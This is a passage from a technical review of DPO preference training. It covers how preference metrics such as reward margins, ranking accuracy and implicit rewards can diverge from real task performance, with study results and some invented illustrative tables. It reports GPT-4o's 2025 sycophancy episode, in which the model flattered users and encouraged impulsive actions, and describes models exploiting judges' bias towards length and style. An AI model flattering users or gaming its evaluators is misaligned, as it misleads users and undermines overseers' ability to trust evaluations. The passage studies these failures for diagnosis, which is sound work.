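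*ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, shows why it helps to plot the chosen and rejected rewards separately. Standard DPO ended with a chosen reward of about +2 and a rejected reward of about −25, while the modified method ended at about +10 and −20. The margins alone, about 27 and 30, would not show how much the chosen rewards differed. The paper describes the DPO run as a case of displacement, but a reward of +2 means that the chosen answers were still more likely than under the reference model. Their reward had fallen from an earlier peak, which a developer would see only by plotting the whole curve.

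An average can also hide opposite changes, such as half the chosen answers gaining 20 nats and half losing 20, so the share of pairs with a negative chosen reward is useful alongside it. Both are worth computing on held-out pairs, since Yang and colleagues found displacement there too.

KL divergence can measure changes in the model's behaviour outside the preference pairs. Measuring it in the usual direction requires samples from the model in training, which DPO doesn't otherwise generate. *From r to Q* gives an identity that avoids this extra sampling. A developer can have the reference model answer a fixed set of prompts once, store the answers, and track their average log-ratio during training. The negative of that average estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. If the prompts include off-target tasks, a sharp rise in the estimate on those tasks would reveal a change that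 preference metrics miss. However, KL measures only how far the model has moved. Gupta and colleagues found that AlphaPO and SimPO moved about equally far from their starting model, but AlphaPO won more comparisons.

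## Why ranking stored answers correctly does not ensure better generated answers

Preventing likelihood displacement would not be enough to make preference metrics a reliable guide to task performance, because they would still measure only stored answers, which the trained model almost never generates. A stored answer with a log-probability of −100, for example, would appear less than once in $10^{43}$ samples.

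In a made-up example, a question has five possible answers, A to E. The dataset contains all but E, and raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to D.

| Answer | Correct | In the dataset | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 20% | 4% |
| B | Yes | Yes | 20% | 2% |
| C | No | Yes | 20% | 1% |
| D | No | Yes | 20% | 0.5% |
| E | No | No | 20% | 92.5% |

The trained model ranks all six pairs of stored answers correctly, and every margin is positive. Preference accuracy and ranking accuracy are both 100%, yet the model's chance of generating a correct answer has dropped from 40% to 6%. More comparisons among the same four answers would not reveal the problem, because none would include E.

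DPO can still improve generated answers, since its effects spread to similar answers outside the dataset. Only a test on generated answers can show whether they improved overall.

### How well tuned models rank stored answers

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on samples of 1,000 pairs from public preference datasets. The datasets include Alpaca Farm, in which several people judged each pair, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For two model families, they scored both the SFT and DPO versions.

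| Model | Alpaca Farm | HH-RLHF test split | Synthetic GPT-J pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B, SFT | 41.9% | 46.7% | 77.8% |
| Tülu 2 7B, DPO | 42.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT | 41.5% | 46.2% | 78.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 42.1% | 46.5% | 79.6% |

Each score differs by at most 0.7 points between the SFT and DPO versions. Many scores are below 50%, partly because the chosen answer is often longer and every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Averaging log-probabilities per token raises the two DPO models to 53% and 54% on Alpaca Farm. But models don't generate text from per-token averages, so it is unclear what these figures mean for users. The synthetic pairs are easier, and GPT-2 ranks 66% of them correctly without preference training.

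Many of these models have undocumented training data, so the test pairs may be unlike the pairs they learned from. Chen and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF themselves and checked how the models ranked the training pairs. At the lowest validation loss, Pythia 2.8B had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that its reference model ranked wrongly. The average margin had grown mostly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

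They also prove how far the loss must fall before a wrong ranking flips. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\text{margin}\ge\beta c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \text{loss}\le\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta c}\big).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on the pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313 when $c=10$, and to 0.0067 when $c=50$. At a loss of 0.0067, the pair's weight in the gradient is also about 0.0067, so the pair has almost no further effect on training.

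A perfectly optimised model would do far better. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen answer, its odds against the rejected answer would be

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When three raters in four agree and $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is $3^{10}\approx 59{,}000$, enough to reverse a 10.9-nat error in the reference model. Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal ranking accuracy of four tuned models on Alpaca Farm for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. The median was between 93% and 99%, while measured accuracies were 40% to 42%. Training therefore stops far from the solution that the DPO derivation describes.

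Chen and colleagues do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. A model could learn to classify stored answers well, and so rank them correctly, while still writing poor text.

### Win rate can fall while stored-answer metrics improve

During the Pythia 2.8B training, Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's own answers at successive checkpoints. Ranking accuracy and win rate against the reference model rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so a developer watching for ordinary overfitting would not have stopped the run.

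They then varied the multiplier on the reference model's log-ratio in the loss. With a multiplier of 1.25 or more (standard DPO uses 1), ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. They speculate that pushing the margin too far damages writing ability acquired in pretraining.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studies the rise and fall more systematically, across three sizes of Pythia model, three losses and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of forum posts with those in the dataset. Win rate rose with KL divergence from the reference model, peaked and then fell. Where $\beta$ constrained the model only weakly, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single epoch. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

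Preference accuracy did not predict these changes. Under DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with win rate. Under IPO there was a weak correlation, but only because larger models scored better on both, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

The fitted curve comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who had studied the same problem in models trained against a separate reward model. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, it is

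$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The curve peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$, where its derivative is zero, and returns to zero at $\log d=a/b$. Between these points, $d$ grows by a factor of $e$ and the KL divergence by a factor of about 7.4. If $R$ is the gain over the starting model, a run with about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the best run has lost everything it gained. This formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this exact shape.

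He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, found the same pattern in a newer model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, then trained it with DPO, using the fine-tuned model as both starting point and reference and searching values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.5. As KL grew, held-out preference accuracy kept rising while win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. They computed preference accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs and win rate from 1,000 generated answers, with GPT-5.2 as the judge and the two answers in random order.

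The size of the fall depends heavily on the run. In a DPO run that He and colleagues used to compare compute use, win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%, and the model still easily beat its SFT baseline. The marked decline came at higher KL, where the model had moved further from its reference.

Preference accuracy can also level off while generated answers are still improving. When He and colleagues trained on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of HH-RLHF, accuracy levelled off at about half the data, but win rate kept rising well beyond that. A flat accuracy curve is therefore a poor reason to stop collecting data.

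The initial rise is not guaranteed either. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) report in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that they could not reproduce DPO's published results on HH-RLHF with the official DPO code. With Hugging Face's trainer, DPO did not beat the SFT baseline, and results varied widely from run to run.

The basic pattern is credible because the experiments used models and judges from several years. But they all tested conversation or summarisation, with a language model as judge, so they don't show how much accuracy a model loses on a task with known answers.

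### How well the implicit reward carries over to new answers

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with a separate, explicit reward model, which DPO does not use. Preference accuracy on held-out pairs only partly tests this, because the prompts are new but the answers usually come from the same sources as the training answers.

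Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit rewards of DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same preference pairs, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% on pairs from other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

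One test by Lin and colleagues closely matches the situation after training. They kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but replaced the stored answers with answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4 compared the new answers. The implicit reward was again less accurate than the explicit one, so changing the source of the answers was enough to produce a gap, even with prompts from the same dataset.

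He and colleagues tested the implicit reward on answers from the model in training. At five checkpoints, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and they compared the implicit reward's ranking of each pair with GPT-5.2's. The two rankings agreed on 60.3% of pairs after a fifth of an epoch and on 54.6% after a full epoch, while chance agreement would be 50%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The implicit reward may have deteriorated, but the pairs may also have become harder to judge if the model's answers grew more alike.

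The implicit reward may depend too much on surface features. He et al. cite *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) as finding that implicit rewards can generalise worse than explicit ones when the tokens in answers change. The definitions suggest why. An explicit reward model computes one score from its internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one per token, so replacing a word with a synonym changes a term in the sum even if the meaning stays the same.

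Length is another such feature. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the length of generated answers explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more when training kept the model close to its reference. A small KL divergence from the reference therefore doesn't show that the model has learned what made the chosen answers better.

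### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a model from preference data alone. They start with two requirements:

- **Respect for preferences.** Suppose there is one prompt, the model always gives answer $y$ and its opponent always gives $y_0$. The model's score must then be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that raters prefer $y$.
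- **Respect for frequency.** If a model behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be the same weighted average of their scores. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

The result follows quickly. Any model is a mixture of models that always give the same answer, and the same is true of any opponent. Averaging over the mixtures gives

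$$\phi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim q}\Big[h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the opponent's distribution over answers. If $h$ leaves its input unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy fails the frequency requirement. Suppose one model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2% and the rejected answer 0.1%, so its ranking accuracy on this pair is 100%. Another gives them 1% and 10%, so its accuracy is 0%. An even mixture of the two models gives the chosen answer 0.6% and the rejected answer 5.05%, so it scores 0% instead of the required average of 50%. Preference accuracy has a similar fault, because it weights answers by how often they occur in the dataset, even if the model rarely writes them.

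The frequency requirement excludes some useful evaluations. Suppose a developer lets a model try a problem twice and counts the problem as solved if either attempt succeeds. The correct answer is 4, and one model always answers 4 while another always answers 5. Their scores are 100% and 0%, but a model that gives each answer half the time, independently on each attempt, succeeds 75% of the time. This score rewards variety, which no weighted average can do. A rule that rejects any model that gives even one dangerous answer also fails the requirement.

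The argument also leaves the choice of $h$ open, and that choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose every answer from model A has a 60% chance of winning, while half of model B's answers always win and the other half win 10% of the time. Model A has the higher ordinary win rate, at 60% to 55%. But if we square the probabilities before averaging, model B scores higher, at 0.505 to 0.36.

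The choice of opponent also matters when preferences are circular. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, a model that always writes A wins 70% of comparisons against a model that always writes B, but only 30% against one that always writes C. Wills and colleagues prove that no reward function can represent such preferences, however large the model, because the score differences around any three answers must sum to zero and so cannot all be positive. Zhang and Ranganath show that when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, one language model maximises win rate against every opponent.

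The most important limit for claims about capability is the restriction to preference data. On a task with known answers, a developer can measure accuracy directly. Suppose an ideal judge always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one and otherwise chooses at random. If the trained model's accuracy is $p$ and the SFT baseline's is $a$, the win rate works out as

$$\text{win rate}=\frac12+\frac{p-a}{2}.$$

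If a judge rewards only correctness and ties count as half a win, an improvement from 60% to 70% accuracy gives a win rate of 55%, and any win rate above 50% means that accuracy has improved. If the judge also rewards style, win rate can rise while accuracy falls.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't imply a higher win rate. This is partly because the answers are stored, but it holds even when the model writes every pair itself. Suppose there are only two possible answers, raters prefer the better one 60% of the time, the reference model writes each half the time, and $\beta=0.1$.

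| Chance of writing the better answer | DPO loss on the model's own pairs | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.6924 | 54.8% |
| 70% | 0.6900 | 52.0% |

The worse model has the lower loss because a model that nearly always writes the better answer mostly produces pairs of identical answers, whose margin is zero and whose loss is 0.693. Online training normally holds the sampled pairs fixed while computing an update, so minimising the loss would not itself push a model from 98% to 70%. But a developer who chose between the two checkpoints by loss would still pick the worse one. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate or another measure besides the loss.

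### Training on the model's own answers

The usual remedy for the mismatch is to train on newly generated answers. In online DPO, the current model writes two answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the model is trained on the pair with the DPO loss. The judge is often an explicit reward model trained on the original preference data.

Lin and colleagues found that further preference training on fresh answers helped Gemma 2B. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 5.88% before preference training and 10.09% after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds on fresh answers raised it to 13.86% when they used an explicit reward model to choose the preferred answers, but only to 11.13% when they used the implicit reward. The extra rounds also used new prompts, so fresh answers may not account for the whole gain. The difference between the two reward methods is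 easier to interpret because the procedure was otherwise the same.

He and colleagues compared offline and online versions of three methods with Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are win rates against the SFT baseline, with GPT-5.2 as judge:

| Method | HH-RLHF, offline | HH-RLHF, online | UltraFeedback, offline | UltraFeedback, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 68.9% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 83.4% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
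| SimPO | 83.0% | 81.2% | 71.9% | 73.8% |

Online training did slightly worse on HH-RLHF in every case and slightly better on UltraFeedback in two of three. Most differences are small relative to the reported uncertainty. Fresh answers alone therefore gave no consistent advantage here.

Online training also makes the result depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues measured this risk in a synthetic setting, where one reward model replaced human raters and labelled the training data for a second, imperfect one. Optimising too hard against the second model lowered the score from the first. A KL penalty can help, although its effect depends on the setup. Çağatan and Akgün found that online reinforcement learning runs with a KL penalty stayed stable. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, every 2.8-billion-parameter run over-optimised and failed to beat the SFT baseline.

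Over-optimisation is not inevitable at moderate training lengths. He et al. trained a model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, against a reward model, and its reward and win rate rose together throughout the range they tested. At similar low KL, DPO had the higher win rate. They also report that the preference accuracy of online-trained models on human labels eventually fell below 50% as KL grew, which they interpret as exploitation of the reward model. This drop is weak evidence about generated answers because preference accuracy is measured on stored pairs.

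Their own method, Ultra-DPO, combines both sources of data. It keeps the DPO loss on human preferences and adds a small term that trains the model on its own answers, with the implicit reward as judge. This achieved the highest win rates in their comparison, 87.8% on HH-RLHF and 78.4% on UltraFeedback, with about 49% more computation than DPO on HH-RLHF. But it was very sensitive to the weight on the added term:

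| Weight on the model's own answers | Peak win rate | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.01 | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 0.03 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.10 | 83.1% | 2.2% |

Even with a better judge, training can still fail to improve the model. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B directly for higher win rates, in some runs using the same judge model for training and for the final evaluation. In those runs, training could not exploit judge errors that the final evaluation would penalise. Several still lost to their starting model, with win rates as low as 35%, while others reached almost 70%. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the spread to the difficulty of optimising the objective and suggest training with several random seeds.

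For tasks with checkable answers, a program can replace the judge. This removes most disputes over labels on those tasks but provides no evidence about off-target tasks. Where a reward model is still necessary, the final evaluation needs a different judge. In He and colleagues' HH-RLHF results, online DPO scored higher than offline DPO on a separate reward model (7.5 against 6.6) but lower when GPT-5.2 was the judge. The reward-model scores for online DPO also varied widely between seeds, so neither version is a clear winner, which a developer using only one of the two judges would not have known.

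## What preference pairs reward besides success at the task

A model can write the kind of answer its preference pairs favour and still get worse at its task. A preference label records which answer a rater liked better but not the reason, which may have little to do with success at the task. DPO therefore rewards any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that makes this explicit. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

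$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The exponent magnifies small imbalances. Suppose answers differ only in whether they use a bulleted list, and lists appear in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones. If the reference model uses a list half the time and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model's odds of using one are $(1.5/0.667)^{10}\approx 3{,}300$ to 1. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it still pushes the model towards using lists, even if they have no effect on correctness.

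### Length

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF conversations and on summaries of forum posts. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. But the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of $\beta$ made them longer.

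In a run on HH-RLHF, the model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT baseline's within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, had peaked. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and KL divergence kept growing but win rate did not improve. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly exploited the judge's bias toward long answers and failed to learn subtler features of quality.

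Their remedy adds the difference in length to the margin inside the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\text{margin}+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. With $\alpha=0.01$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the sum, which lowers the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns less from pairs whose label length could explain. In the two-epoch comparison, the regularised model finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

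Balancing answer lengths in the dataset may not be enough to prevent a bias towards longer answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is itself sensitive to length. Its modified loss shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

### Tone, formatting and biased judges

Language models label many preference datasets and judge the comparisons behind most win rates, so the same bias can affect both training and evaluation. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judge models to rate answers on five criteria and overall. Across the models they evaluated, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts, since a judge's overall rating of an answer may influence its ratings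 on every criterion.

A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. Feuer and colleagues took one model's answers, altered all of them in the same way and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Making one important fact false in each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Comparing the sarcasm result with the false-fact result is a little unfair, because the tone affects every sentence and the false fact only one. The compression result is better evidence, because the rewriting instructions forbade changes to factual claims. Newer judges may be better at catching errors.

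Feuer and colleagues also trained three supervised versions of Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback. They scored each model on world-knowledge questions with known answers and had a judge compare its conversational answers with GPT-4's.

| Supervised training data | World knowledge before DPO | World knowledge after DPO | Win rate against GPT-4 before DPO | Win rate against GPT-4 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
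| Tülu | 25.5 | 24.5 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 21.8 | 18.0% | 40.8% |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 21.4 | 9.2% | 13.8% |

World knowledge scores fell in all three cases while win rate rose, more than doubling in two of them. The losses are small, but each score is uncertain by only about half a point. Safety scores improved by 0.4 to 5 points, and changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. All three runs used the same preference data, so other datasets might not have this effect.

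Rewarding a style does the most harm on tasks that leave no room for it. When the correct output is only a label, training on preference pairs that differ in style can even make task performance collapse.

### Mislabelled pairs

Some labels may not even record preferences correctly. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open preference datasets by scoring both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 20–30% of pairs. The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer such reversals.

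The original label on a reversed pair may still be correct, because many pairs are near-ties and the reward model has its own biases. The reward model's training data also included UltraFeedback, so it isn't a fully independent check on that dataset. Removing the reversed pairs still helped. Djuhera and colleagues trained supervised versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with and without them, and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. The SFT baselines scored 50.09 and 56.55.

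| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Filtering raised the average in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though it left less data. It didn't bring every task's score back to its level before DPO. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, Llama scored 43.25 before DPO, 41.93 after training on all of TuluDPO and 42.68 after training on the filtered version.

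The mix of tasks matters too. When Djuhera and colleagues pooled the five datasets and filtered only by preference order, Llama averaged 51.74, below its score with unfiltered TuluDPO. Their full recipe also selected for prompt quality and kept task types balanced, and it raised the average to 56.04 with 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO. Without the preference filter, that recipe averaged 52.86.

Wrong labels also change how to read preference accuracy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a model that always favours the better answer scores 75%. It can score higher on its training pairs only by learning the errors. A model cannot predict random errors on held-out pairs, so an accuracy well above 75% on those pairs would mean the errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, and the model has learned it.

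### Easy pairs and surface cues

A pair can be easy to rank because one answer is much better, or because a superficial feature distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. Suppose every chosen answer opens with "Certainly" and every rejected answer with "Well", and the model initially gives each opening a probability of 50%. If training raises "Certainly" to almost 100% and lowers "Well" to $e^{-30}$, the log-ratios differ by 30 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 3 and preference accuracy is 100%, even if the model's predictions after the first word haven't changed. The pair's weight in the gradient has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, so the model now learns little from the rest of the answer.

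Preference pairs with large quality gaps can still be useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with larger rating gaps produced higher preference accuracy, larger reward margins and better win rates. But language models both rated the original answers and judged the trained models' answers, so a shared bias towards certain styles could produce the same pattern.

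Selecting pairs by reward gap looks less favourable on benchmarks with known answers. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps in another dataset, HelpSteer3, average scores fell by 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Keeping every pair that the reward model ranked in the labelled order raised the averages by 0.72 and 0.37 points, respectively. Selecting by gap may have lowered scores partly because it discarded 60% of the pairs.

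Comments are an obvious surface cue in Code-Preference-Pairs. The chosen programs work and include explanatory comments, while the rejected ones contain planted bugs that no comment points out. In some pairs the two programs do the same thing and only the comments differ. A model could therefore reach a large reward margin by learning to write comments.

The models evidently learned more than that. After training on this dataset, Llama's score on HumanEval, which runs the generated code, rose from 57.93 to 70.68, and Qwen's rose from 72.66 to 84.54. But Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 54.95 to 45.05, while Qwen's barely changed. The audit didn't test whether the comments contributed to Llama's drop, and training only on code is an equally plausible cause.

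### The quality of the chosen answers

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of chosen and rejected answers separately. They started from the supervised Tülu 3 8B model and measured quality with a reward model's scores. In one set of experiments, they improved the chosen answers and kept the gap between the two answers roughly constant. In another, they kept the chosen answers and widened the gap by using worse rejected ones. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

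| Change to the preference pairs | Win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, large gap | 24.3% → 33.0% | 80.5% → 81.2% |
| Better chosen answers, small gap | 21.3% → 28.4% | 78.0% → 80.8% |
| Same high-scoring chosen answers, wider gap | 31.6% → 33.0% | 81.3% → 81.2% |
| Same slightly lower-scoring chosen answers, wider gap | 28.4% → 29.2% | 80.8% → 80.5% |

Better chosen answers improved both win rate and mathematics. Worse rejected answers raised win rate slightly and did not improve mathematics, although in the last row they more than tripled the quality gap. Making rejected answers worse is a poor way to improve a model, even if it makes the pairs easier to separate. The evidence that better chosen answers help is strongest for win rate, but some of that gain may reflect style, because "quality" here means a reward model's score.

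Preference training can weaken some abilities even when the chosen answers are good. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of human-written conversations, all the DPO models scored below the SFT baseline on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit instructions. The baseline scored 74.3%. The model trained on the weakest chosen answers scored 66.5%, although its win rate had risen from 12.7% to 15.2%. The model trained on the best chosen answers, with the same rejected ones, scored 72.3%.

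The preference loss was probably not the main cause of the drop in IFEval score. When Pan and colleagues continued supervised training on the best chosen answers, the model scored 71.5%, so those answers were enough to produce the drop without any rejected ones. In the same comparison, a version of DPO that sampled its rejected answers from the model being trained scored 71.8%. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small $\beta$, this version approximates supervised training on the chosen answers plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

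### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, became sycophantic because of an update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began reversing the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

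Before release, the model's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user results. Those results were a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on them.

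This case shows the same weakness in preference feedback at a much larger scale, with real users as the judges. It was not a case of a rising DPO margin, though. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and neither account reports a reward margin.

### Finding which feature supplies the margin

A developer can test for these problems by grouping held-out pairs by how the chosen and rejected answers differ, then comparing the groups' reward margins. This requires the margin of each pair, because the logged average combines them all. The developer also records which answer in each pair is longer, which uses lists or headings, how each one opens and, where the task allows it, whether each is correct.

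Features often occur together, so it helps to vary one while holding another fixed. Here is an invented result for a model with an average margin of about 2, where 70% of the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones:

| Correctness | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen answer is correct | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| Both answers are correct | 2.9 | −0.5 |

Length changes the margin by 3.4, while correctness changes it by only 0.2. The model has mostly learned to favour long answers, and on average it ranks the pair wrongly when the correct answer is shorter. With many features, regressing the margin on all of them can separate their effects in the same way, provided the dataset contains enough pairs in which different features point to different answers.

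In standard DPO, an answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so a developer can also split the margin by position. Adding up the contributions of the opening phrase, the formatting and the final answer separately would reveal the "Certainly" shortcut.

An analysis of the stored pairs can miss a bias that appears in generated answers. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on the stored answers, but on the DPO models' own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward. The developer should repeat the analysis on newly generated answers. A more direct test is to write two versions of the same answer, one plain and correct, the other polished but wrong on a key fact, and see which has the higher implicit reward.

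## Experiments that track the margin and task performance together

Few studies measure the reward margin and performance on tasks with known answers in the same training runs. The most detailed is by Yuan, who trained the language model Qwen3.5-4B eight times with different random seeds. The margin rose to between 6 and 8 in every run. Performance barely changed on one of the three tasks Yuan tested, fell slightly on another and collapsed on the third.

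### Three tasks under one margin

Yuan trained a model to answer questions about company filings, first with supervised training on 862 examples, which produced the SFT baseline, and then with preference training on 549 pairs. In 378 of the pairs, the chosen answer was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was the same analysis cut to about half that length, with its numbers, dates and section references removed. In the other 171, both answers called a software tool with the same arguments, but the rejected one named the wrong tool. The loss was length-normalised DPO with a retention term. Training updated only small adapters, equal to 0.034% of the model's parameters.

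Each task has 160 questions. For extraction, the model reads a passage and returns the company's stock ticker, the section and the filing date. For tool calling, it writes the call in JSON, a standard data format. For routing, it has to reply with one of five labels. Harmless differences in wording don't affect the scores.

| Task | In the preference pairs | SFT baseline | After training | Change | Range over 8 runs |
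|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| JSON tool calls | Yes | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Routing | No | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

Extraction was the only task to pass the equivalence test that Yuan had fixed in advance. The log would not have shown these differences, because it gives one margin for the whole model. The usual check for overfitting would not have revealed a problem either, because the held-out margin kept pace with the training margin.

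The final chosen reward would not have revealed the problem either. By the last step, the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen by 0.05 nats per token on average, while that of the rejected answers had fallen by 14.2. This fall accounted for at least 96% of the margin at every checkpoint. Routing collapsed even though the retention term had probably kept the log-probability of the chosen answers stable, as intended.

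Tool calling got worse despite having 171 training pairs in the preference data, while extraction had none and did not get worse, so missing coverage doesn't explain which tasks declined. Over the eight runs, the model got 45 tool calls wrong that the baseline had got right. In 35 of them, the tool was correct but the ticker was wrong. The preference pairs contrasted only the tool names, so they never marked a wrong ticker as worse.

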